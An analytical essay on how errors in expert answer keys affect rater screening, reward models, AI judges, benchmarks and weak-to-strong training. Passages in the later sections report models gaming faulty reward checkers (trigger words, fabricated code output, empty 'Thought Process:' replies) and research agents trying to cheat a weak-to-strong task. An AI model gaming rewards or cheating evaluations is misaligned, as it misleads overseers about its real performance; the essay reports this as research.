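Good but imperfect raters do even worse than perfect ones. On yes/no items, a rater who is right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, agrees with the panel on 74.5% of items and fails about 60% of single rounds. A longer test helps the perfect rater if the panel's error rate is below 20%, the share of disagreements the pass mark allows. With 100 gold items, the perfect rater's chance of failing a round falls from 17% to about 7%. If the panel is wrong on more than 20% of items, a longer test makes failure more likely.

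Developers usually pick gold items on which the experts agreed. These should contain fewer mistakes than the rest, but they may still contain many. In the earlier example of a panel with a common misconception, about 14% of the unanimous labels were wrong.

### Checks of attention and checks of opinion

Gold items are supposed to catch people who click at random or don't understand the task, but they can also catch people who read carefully and disagree. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin and Zhu, 2018) traces the problem to two assumptions behind most quality control for online workers: that most workers are reliable, and that a worker who usually agrees with the majority is more likely to be reliable. On questions with more than one defensible answer, methods based on these assumptions can't distinguish a worker's taste from a lack of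 skill.

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, used both kinds of check. IBM, where they work, wanted an AI system that could recognise good arguments on topics such as gambling and flu vaccination. Online workers said whether an argument was for or against the topic, then whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The test questions covered only the first judgment, because the researchers considered the second too subjective. They discarded the work of anyone who failed 20% or more of the test questions.

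That choice probably kept many careful workers from being removed. Their average kappa with each other was 0.69 on whether an argument was for or against, which suggests that they had read it, but only 0.1 on whether it was good enough to recommend. A test on the recommendation answers would have removed people more or less at random. Toledo and colleagues did, however, discard workers who said yes to 80% or more of the recommendation questions. This rule removes people who click "yes" without thinking, but also anyone who is generous.

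In a second task, workers chose between two arguments, and this time the test questions did cover quality. The researchers dropped anyone who failed 30% or more. In later rounds, the "correct" answer was whatever at least 90% of earlier workers had chosen, so only someone with quite unusual views, or someone who wasn't paying attention, would miss three in ten. The screening was also fair because the question asked which argument *most people* would prefer, so a worker who predicted the majority was doing the job as described. A developer who asks for raters' own judgment but screens them this way would be grading them on whether they match the majority, which isn't what they were asked to do.

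Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided that mismatch. They collected 233,319 choices between AI responses from 3,603 people in five countries, whom they told to rely solely on their own opinions. They removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, none of which depended on preferring the right answer. In the attention tests, only one response was relevant to the request. If a prompt asked for a school science essay, the others might be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. People who failed two or more of these tests had to leave the study.

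People also had to explain some of their choices in writing (28% in the main phase), and auditors rated the explanations as high, medium or low quality. The auditors looked for thoughtless answers, copied text and signs of AI writing. All explanations had to be in English, although two-thirds of the comparisons were in other languages, so some careful people may have scored badly because of their English.

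Checks like these work well when a developer wants to know what people prefer. They aren't enough for medical replies, because a rater can read every word, explain their choice clearly and still believe something false about potassium. A developer who needs knowledgeable raters has to test what they know, and the test can't be more accurate than its answer key.

### Raters with unusual standards

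Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 partly for raters whose standards of good work didn't match their organisation's norms. They advised organisations to identify these raters and use the training to bring their standards closer to everyone else's. A rater could be identified this way whether their standards were worse than the organisation's or better.

Uggerslev and Sulsky later used the training to study such raters in *Using frame-of-reference training to understand the implications of rater idiosyncrasy* (2008). Their work belongs to a literature on raters whose own theories of good performance may conflict with the official one. Stamoulis tested Bernardin and Buckley's idea that raters with unusual standards would gain the most from training, while those who already shared the organisation's standard would change little. The training made raters more accurate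 overall, but Stamoulis found no sign that it helped the unusual raters more than the others. Accuracy here again means closeness to scores set in advance, so Stamoulis couldn't have identified a rater whose own standard was better.

Stamoulis describes two ways a rater's standard can be unusual. Some raters consistently overestimate or underestimate how good a behaviour is, and others don't notice which behaviours tend to go together. The rater who knows about salt substitutes applies the same standard of safety as the panel but knows one fact that the panel doesn't, so neither description fits.

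Unusual standards are also common among trained, experienced raters. In *Workplace-based assessment*, Govaerts, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2012) asked 34 Dutch family doctors to think aloud while they watched videos of medical students with patients. All the doctors supervised trainees and had learned to observe and evaluate them. Together they judged the students on 17 aspects of performance, such as empathy, physical examination and time management, but they differed a lot in which ones they used. The experienced supervisors differed from each other about as much as the newer ones did.

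*Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees at work, says that such habits can be useful if they rest on strong clinical evidence. An expert in patient-centred interviewing, for example, may pay close attention to how a trainee talks to patients and ignore much of the rest. Boscardin and colleagues go further and argue that assessments should accommodate raters' idiosyncrasies, because these may reflect important differences. The condition about evidence seems to me an important limit on that argument, because some idiosyncrasies, such as judging trainees by their handshakes, have no such evidence behind them.

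### Two coders against the answer key

In one recent project, trained people disagreed with an answer key that later turned out to be partly wrong. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) presents a test of whether AI models can follow changes in Chinese government policy. Each item pairs an earlier policy paragraph with a later one. Coders decide whether the later paragraph continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier policy, or is unrelated to it.

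The first set of gold labels followed a loose rule, under which two paragraphs were unrelated only if their subjects were clearly different. The researchers then tightened the rule to count paragraphs as related only if they belonged to the same programme or initiative. They gave two new coders a guide to the strict rule and 90 practice pairs with gold labels and written reasons. The coders then took a blind test of 30 pairs, 16 of which would be labelled differently under the two rules.

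| Comparison after training | Same answer out of 30 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder and gold label | 5 | 0.038 |
| Second coder and gold label | 4 | 0.008 |
| The two coders | 20 | 0.519 |

Both coders would have failed any ordinary certification test. But they agreed with each other about as well as the project's earlier coders had, so carelessness doesn't easily explain their low scores. They had mostly applied the strict rule from their training, while the labels they were scored against were made under the loose rule. The scores were recorded after the training, so they don't show how much it changed the coders' minds.

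The researchers later checked 158 pairs from the full set for gold labels that implied a document from one city had revised another city's policy, which it can't do. They changed 60 labels to "irrelevant", including three in the blind test that both coders had called irrelevant. Correcting those three would raise the coders' scores to only 8 and 7 out of 30, because most of the disagreement was about the rule, not the facts. A programme that had dismissed the coders for their low scores would have lost the people who had spotted the mistakes.

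### How often the minority is right

When trainees disagree with an expert panel, the trainees are usually wrong. Suppose a trainee is right on 70% of yes/no items, a panel is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 items, they will disagree on about 34. The trainee will be right on 7 of these (0.7 × 0.1) and the panel on 27 (0.3 × 0.9). A developer who replaced the panel's answer with the trainee's whenever they disagreed would introduce almost four mistakes for each one corrected.

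But the developer could check the disputed items instead of assuming that either the panel or the trainee is right. If the check always found the right answer, the key's accuracy would rise from 90% to 97%, since only the three items that both got wrong would still be wrong. The developer would need to examine only 34 items. So even a trainee who is wrong in four out of five disagreements can help improve the key.

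If checking all 34 costs too much, the developer needs some way to guess which objections are sound. One clue is who objects. Jin and Zhu use a formula in which a worker's chance of being right depends on the gap between the worker's expertise and the difficulty of the question:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−(expertise − difficulty))

On a question of difficulty 3, a worker with expertise 1 is right 12% of the time, while one with expertise 5 is right 88% of the time. Jin and Zhu call such questions deceptive because most people get them wrong. A developer can look for them by checking, for each question, whether the raters who score best on the other questions tend to reject the panel's answer. This works only if the panel is mostly right on those other questions, since otherwise the raters who score best are just the ones who share its mistakes.

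Another clue is whether dissenters agree with each other. In one of Jin and Zhu's datasets, workers who judged whether photographs showed fashion items fell into three groups, each with similar answers. Workers who judged whether two product descriptions matched didn't form groups. Jin and Zhu interpret the groups as differences in taste. Groups could also form because some workers know a fact that the others don't, or because some have learned the same falsehood, and the answers would look much the same in all three cases.

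### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

A well-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to get it wrong. As a result, "no" gets more votes than the crowd predicted, even if "yes" wins.

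Suppose ten pharmacists judge the reply about salt substitutes.

| Pharmacists | Own answer | Average prediction of the "safe" vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 who have forgotten about potassium | Safe | 90% |
| 3 who remember it | Unsafe | 80% |

The average predicted vote for "safe" is (7 × 90% + 3 × 80%) / 10, or 87%, but only 70% vote that way. The method chooses "unsafe" because it gets 30% of the vote, more than the predicted 13%.

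Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. If a panel's majority is wrong on 15% of items, a similar improvement would reduce that to about 12%.

The method treats a dissenter's awareness of being in a minority as a sign of knowledge, which can lead to serious errors. Suppose the three pharmacists had instead heard a false rumour about a harmless product and knew that few colleagues had heard it. Their votes and predictions could be exactly those in the table, and the method would select the rumour as the answer. The theory excludes this case by assuming that people may have seen different evidence but all interpret it in the same, correct way, which real experts don't always do.

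The method is also a poor fit for the panels most developers use. Suppose two of three experts say "safe" and expect 10% of the panel to disagree, while the third says "unsafe" and expects half the panel to agree. "Unsafe" gets 33% of the votes, more than the average prediction of 23%, so the method picks the dissenter's answer. It would do the same in most two-to-one splits, whoever was right. If all three experts make the same mistake, the method can't correct it because there is no minority answer to pick.

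The results for forecasts are less impressive than those for facts. Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on football games, basketball games and American midterm elections. The method did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when they used people whose expertise they had tested. A developer could reasonably use it to decide which items to check first, but I wouldn't use it to rewrite an answer key. Asking raters before training would also be better, because afterwards they may all know what the panel thinks.

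### How to protect raters who are right

The cheapest remedy is to use gold items only where the answer is settled. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives a statistical reason for this. In one version of its model, an annotator works carefully on a share θ of the items and flips a coin on the rest. If careful people give the gold answer with probability p, the annotator matches it with probability

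θp + (1 − θ)/2

If annotators must match at least 15 of 20 gold labels to pass, someone who flips a coin on every item matches 50% on average and passes about 2% of the time. A careful annotator who has a 95% chance of matching each label almost always passes, but if that chance drops to 60% because the items are contested, the same annotator passes just 13% of the time. Contested gold items therefore remove careful annotators without catching many more careless ones. Gold items should also look like ordinary items, or annotators will save their effort for the gold ones.

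This model treats every miss as a sign of low effort or bad luck, so it cannot account for a rater who works carefully and disagrees for a good reason. A high p also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because nearly all careful people may share a misconception. "Settled" should therefore mean that something other than the panel's confidence supports the answer, such as a hospital record, a calculation or the warning on a drug's label. If that reduced the share of wrong gold items from 15% to 5%, the perfect rater's chance of failing at least one of four rounds would fall from 53% to 1%. However, a test made only of settled cases is a poor measure of how well raters handle difficult ones.

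Written reasons help the developer notice when a rater is right and the panel is wrong. If a rater writes "salt substitutes contain potassium, and this user takes lisinopril" rather than "seems risky", the developer can look up the claim in a minute. But someone who knows the subject has to read the reasons. Zhang and colleagues' auditors could recognise a lazy explanation, but recognising a correct one is much harder. Trainees who are merely complying will also write whatever reasons they think the panel wants, unless the developer makes clear that a good objection won't lower their marks.

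Appeals let raters act on their reasons. Toledo and colleagues let workers contest test questions and disabled the unsuitable ones while the task was still running. Even a modest appeals process could save many good raters. In the example, about 60% of the perfect raters who fail a single round miss exactly five gold items, one too many, so a single successful appeal would let them pass. For appeals to help, the programme has to correct the key, re-mark everyone who answered the item, and bring back anyone it removed because of the mistake.

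The panel that made the answer key shouldn't be the only judge of appeals, because its members may repeat their original reasoning. An outside expert could review disputed items without knowing which answer was the panel's. To prevent raters from contesting everything, the programme could limit each rater to a few appeals and not count successful ones against that limit.

The last remedy is to reward raters when their dissent later proves right. There must also be a penalty for dissent that proves wrong, or raters will dissent just for the chance of a reward. If a correct dissent earns 3 points and a mistaken one loses 1, a rater gains on average from dissenting whenever they have more than a 25% chance of being right. Equal rewards and penalties raise that threshold to 50%. A developer looking for rare, serious dangers may prefer the lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

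Raters who depart from the panel's key lose marks immediately and may never receive a reward for being right. Suppose a rater loses one point for each departure, and the developer eventually checks the outcomes of 5% of items. Even a rater who is certain of being right can expect to gain from dissenting only if the reward is more than 20 points. It would be simpler to suspend the penalty on any item a rater has formally disputed until someone has checked it.

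## What AI models learn from raters trained on panel labels

The panel's mistake about salt substitutes can affect many more people than the raters who lose marks over it. Suppose the developer's raters learn from the key that a salt substitute is safe for someone who takes lisinopril. When they compare two chatbot replies, they tend to choose the one that suggests a salt substitute over the one that warns about potassium. The developer trains a reward model on their choices, which then scores millions of replies that no person reads. Further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, so it suggests salt substitutes more often.

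### Why random errors partly cancel out

Reward models usually treat raters' choices between two replies as evidence of how far apart the replies are in quality:

difference in reward = ln(share of raters who choose A / share who choose B)

The table applies this to a reply that warns about potassium and one that suggests a salt substitute. A positive difference means the warning scores higher.

| Raters | Share who choose the warning | Difference in reward |
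| --- | --- | --- |
| Well informed | 90% | +2.20 |
| Well informed, but a random 20% of choices are flipped | 74% | +1.05 |
| Trained on the mistaken key | 20% | −1.39 |

When raters make random slips, the reward model still scores the warning above the dangerous reply, though by a smaller margin, and more comparisons make that ranking more certain. If the raters learned the wrong answer key, the model scores the dangerous reply higher, and collecting more of their comparisons only reinforces the error.

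*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model is likely to learn a bias that raters share because they work under the same conditions, and that training a chatbot on the reward model's scores can make the bias more visible.

A reward model can also apply what it has learned to other questions. It might learn to score warnings about unusual drug interactions badly, including ones the panel would have approved. Or, if the panel labelled other questions about potassium correctly, those labels might partly correct the mistake. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal little about which had happened. If these questions make up 1% of the test, getting all of them wrong lowers the score by only one percentage point. If the same panel labelled the test, getting them wrong raises the score.

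### Experiments with planted errors

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels and tested on clean ones. With half the training labels replaced at random, a reward model scored 0.757 on a test where guessing scores 0.5, and with three-quarters replaced it still scored 0.722. Shifting the ratings consistently in one direction made almost no difference. A shared error is therefore not always harmful. If raters are all equally generous, the order of the replies stays the same, but it changes if they all favour one kind of reply.

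Researchers have studied planted errors more thoroughly at the next stage, where a model learns from rewards. They mostly use maths or programming problems and an automatic checker, which leaves out the raters but means the right answers are known. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. For random errors, they give a simple measure of how much a model can still learn:

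gap in average reward between right and wrong answers = 1 − share of wrong answers approved − share of right answers rejected

If a checker approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers is 0.5, and the model should learn about half as fast as with a perfect checker. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced the gap to 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when it trained on clean rewards.

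Random errors sometimes do more harm. Another model in the same study collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. In a different study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3 to 5 points.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that had the right answers but made errors they had chosen.

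| Planted error | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Random approvals of wrong answers or rejections of right ones | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Approves wrong answers that are close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early, at 64.3% |
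| Approves any answer containing "python" | Collapse to 0.6% |

With a faultless checker, the score was 85.6%. The two trigger words had different effects because the models used them in different ways. They could write "Certainly!" and then do the sum as usual. Once nearly every answer won a reward, training no longer pushed them to improve, but they kept the skill they had. To use "python", they wrote code and made up its output, so training rewarded them for skipping the sum.

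The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these results. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker approve near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors than when it approved them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. A one-sided error pushes answers in one direction. By the same reasoning, a panel that is always slightly too tolerant of high doses could do more harm than one that errs more often but in both directions.

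The researchers also tried using a faultless checker for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten mostly fixed the early stops but only slowed the collapse. They prevented the collapse by using it for every second step. This suggests that developers could gain a great deal by checking even a small share of ratings against outcomes, but not where the panel's mistake leads the model directly away from the right answer, as the salt substitute error does.

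Wrongly rejecting correct answers may do more harm in other kinds of work than these results suggest. A model that loses marks for one number format can write the same number in another. But if a panel rejects every warning about potassium, the chatbot has no other correct reply to switch to.

Models also learn to exploit rater errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with an AI judge that gave too much credit to phrases that usually introduce reasoning. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

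Some papers reach more optimistic conclusions because they test a different kind of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that training on programming problems tolerates moderate noise, but notes that its controlled tests don't model a checker's persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that real labelling errors are often systematic.

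None of these experiments follows an error from a panel to a finished model. A developer could do so by planting 20 false claims in an answer key, half of them applied consistently and half at random. Counting how many appear in the raters' labels, the reward model's scores and the chatbot's answers would show where to spend money on checking.

### When a judge matches the experts better than they match each other

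In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained experts and two AI judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored chatbot replies to people in distress for three behaviours: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own view of it. On endorsement, the experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.40, while the judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65.

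It would be easy to conclude that the judges are better than the experts. But an average contains less noise than one person's scores, so it is easier to match. If two experts' scores correlate at r, a third expert who is just as good should correlate with their average at

r / √((1 + r) / 2)

Weighted kappa isn't quite a correlation, but the formula gives a reasonable idea of what to expect.

| Behaviour | The two experts with each other | Expected for a third expert against their average | The two AI judges against their average |
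| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

The judges do worse than a third expert probably would on the first two behaviours and better on endorsement. The endorsement result is based on 60 replies, and the experts' true agreement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues warn against reading such figures as evidence that the judges outperform experts. Even if a judge did predict the experts' average better than any one expert could, it might do so by reproducing mistakes the experts share.

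The same study also shows why a developer might want expert labels. Ordinary people, deciding by majority vote, noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. They also rated friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed users' views more. A reward model trained on their ratings would have done little to discourage the extra endorsement.

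### Why AI judges agree

Developers often use several AI judges and trust an answer more when they agree. Song, Zheng and Xu tested this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), where three judges scored 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks at 11 settings for randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on individual answers (0.72). Developers can therefore trust the ranking much more than the individual scores, which are used to train models.

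Part of the agreement came from the scoring guide. When each judge wrote its own guide, the correlation fell to about 0.24. Giving the judges the same headings, without describing good work under each one, restored 62% of the total agreement. People who train on the same panel's guide probably also agree partly because they share it.

Judges can also respond to the same superficial features. One answer was a pitch for a company that would sell private tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. Both praised its presentation and missed that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

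Across answers from two models, this extra step lowered the judges' agreement from about 0.65 to 0.48. Song and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the earlier agreement was largely superficial. But the step also had the judges write their own scoring guides, which by itself lowers agreement, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier agreement was superficial.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine AI judges with answer keys and found their errors so similar that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of better judges can be even more alike. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the key on 92% of comparisons on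 average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the key on 93%. On a set of safety questions, they averaged 71% and their majority vote reached only 68%.

These calculations treat the answer key as correct. Suppose that 4% of its labels are wrong, and that three judges each give the right answer 96% of the time, with independent errors. All three will usually reject the wrong labels, and each rejection will count as an error. The judges will appear to be right on 92% of items, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.46, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors hardly changed the correlation for their weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors that a few bad labels would matter less. Hossain and colleagues don't identify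 why the strong judges' errors are so similar.

A developer could use strong AI judges from different companies to look for mistakes in the panel's labels. Experts who weren't on the panel could then re-examine the items where every judge disagrees with the panel's label. They would find some errors that the judges share and perhaps some that the panel made.

### What expert-graded benchmarks report

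The main expert-graded tests are usually published with a measure of how well the experts agree, but the measures differ, so the table gives percentages for some tests and macro F1 for others. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, so it gives both equal weight.

| Test | What experts judge | Experts with each other | Automated grader with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
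| HealthBench | Whether medical answers meet written criteria | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% (macro F1 0.709) |
| JHealthBench-L | The same, in Japan | F1 0.756 | Not given here |
| ClinConsensus | The same, in China | Macro F1 0.706 to 0.837 | Not given here |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of professional work is better | 71% | 66% |

The HealthBench figures come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians' raw agreement in the same data was slightly higher, at 77.5%, so the range probably reflects a stricter measure. The paper also found that physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. Filling in missing details might therefore raise agreement more than choosing different physicians, whose leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades,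 but missing information still accounted for only a small part of the disagreement.

*GDPval* (2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the work without knowing who did it. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer and errors are independent, the experts are right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%, so the gap in accuracy is wider than the five-point gap in agreement. Under the same assumptions, a perfect grader would match the experts only about 82% of the time. The grader, which OpenAI built, also matched experts less well on work by capable OpenAI models.

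In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians made 82,500 matched decisions each. Agreement between the groups was poor on about 29% of cases answered by Claude Opus 4.6, but on only 5% to 7% of cases answered by GPT-5.2 and two other models. A single agreement figure for a whole test can therefore hide large differences in agreement between the models being compared.

*JHealthBench-L* contains an example of a consistent error in an answer key. Its developers compared a machine translation of HealthBench's criteria with a version that physicians had adapted to Japan. The translated criteria still assumed foreign ambulance numbers, medicines and guidelines. The two versions ranked 18 AI models in much the same order, so someone who looked only at the ranking would hardly notice the problem. But they gave different verdicts on 17.7% of the changed criteria, compared with 7.3% when the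 researchers repeated the grading. A model trained on the translated criteria could learn to give Japanese patients advice meant for another country.

### When the model knows more than the panel

A model trained on imperfect labels doesn't have to copy all their mistakes. AI researchers study this through weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for human raters who know less than the system they are training. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

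gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on correct labels could score 90%. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the most hopeful recent result. Two human researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on maths problems and 47% on programming problems it hadn't been designed for.

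This shows that a strong student can far outperform a weak teacher, at least in small models. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. The company says this was an early trial of one idea with a simple scoring method.

The result is also less reassuring about panels than it seems, because the agents found a method that worked with poor labels by using a server that scored each idea against correct answers. A developer with only panel labels could apply the same method but couldn't check whether it had worked. A model that stopped repeating the panel's mistakes would score worse against those labels.

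Some of the agents tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows what can happen when a model is trained on its own most common answer and that answer is wrong. If the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, those wrong attempts are rewarded and the right ones are not. So 90% of its attempts receive the wrong reward, and the more often the model repeats the wrong answer, the more training reinforces it.

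A model can outperform individual experts on tests based on expert criteria. On HealthBench Professional, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) found that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access, by meeting more of the criteria that physicians had written. This is an achievement, since one physician will often forget something that several would remember together. But a reply earns nothing for a correct point that the criteria leave out, and loses marks if it contradicts a criterion that is wrong.

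### Research judgment and the choice of target

Tests of whether AI models can choose good research projects use different standards for a right answer. TASTE uses other researchers' preferences, while the tests below use reviewers' scores, publication, a research community's later choices, or the results of experiments.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and asked 12 AI models whether the remaining proposals were methodologically sound. They compared the answers with the scores that reviewers had given the papers. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had scored poorly. Telling the models to be strict reduced this to 20%, but they then recognised only 36% of the sound proposals. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of the flaws may not have been visible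 in the proposals. To make the comparison fairer, experts judged 327 proposals from the same information as the models. Measured against those judgments, the models' false approval rate was 65%, so most of the apparent optimism remained.

Journals' publication decisions can serve as training labels, so no new panel is needed. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained small models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an idea. On 120 ideas from management research, the best model was right 59% of the time. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 42% of the time, and leading general-purpose models averaged 31%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

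The trained model had learned from 4,479 published ideas and their journal tiers, while the editors had no such training. The result might therefore reflect training on outcomes as much as it reflects AI. Gong and colleagues call a journal's tier a proxy for how a field values work, rather than for the work's true quality. Editors and reviewers decide what to publish, so the tier where a paper appears is itself the result of expert judgments.

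*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found a similar link in finance. Papers with AI scores one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three journal. In a smaller accounting sample, the scores for correctness predicted publication, but those for originality and significance didn't. The models may be poor judges of originality, or editors may reward something else that they call originality, and publication records can't show which explanation is right.

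*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents, which had read research published up to the end of 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. An agent with a good idea that nobody had yet pursued would score badly on this measure, so experts also reviewed some of the proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that matched no human paper. This makes it less likely that the agents had found good ideas that people had not yet pursued, although reviewers from the same field as the papers' writers may undervalue the same unfashionable ideas.

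TasteVal, the test in which Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than the best human expert, scores the results of experiments. A model can therefore score higher than the experts, which is impossible when the experts' choices are the answer key. Jaffe and Sherburn, who developed the test, report that leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final results, regardless of how much computing power they used, doubled only about every 15 months. Because these rates differ so much, test designers who score outcomes still have to decide which outcome matters.

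In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Other AI agents then attempted all of the experiments. Kanke checked the predictions against the results and used a panel of three AI models to judge which experiments had been worth running. The predictions were better than a simple base rate. The models' top-ranked experiments were more likely than a random choice to be the most valuable, but there was no clear evidence that the rankings did better than picking the first experiment each model had written down.
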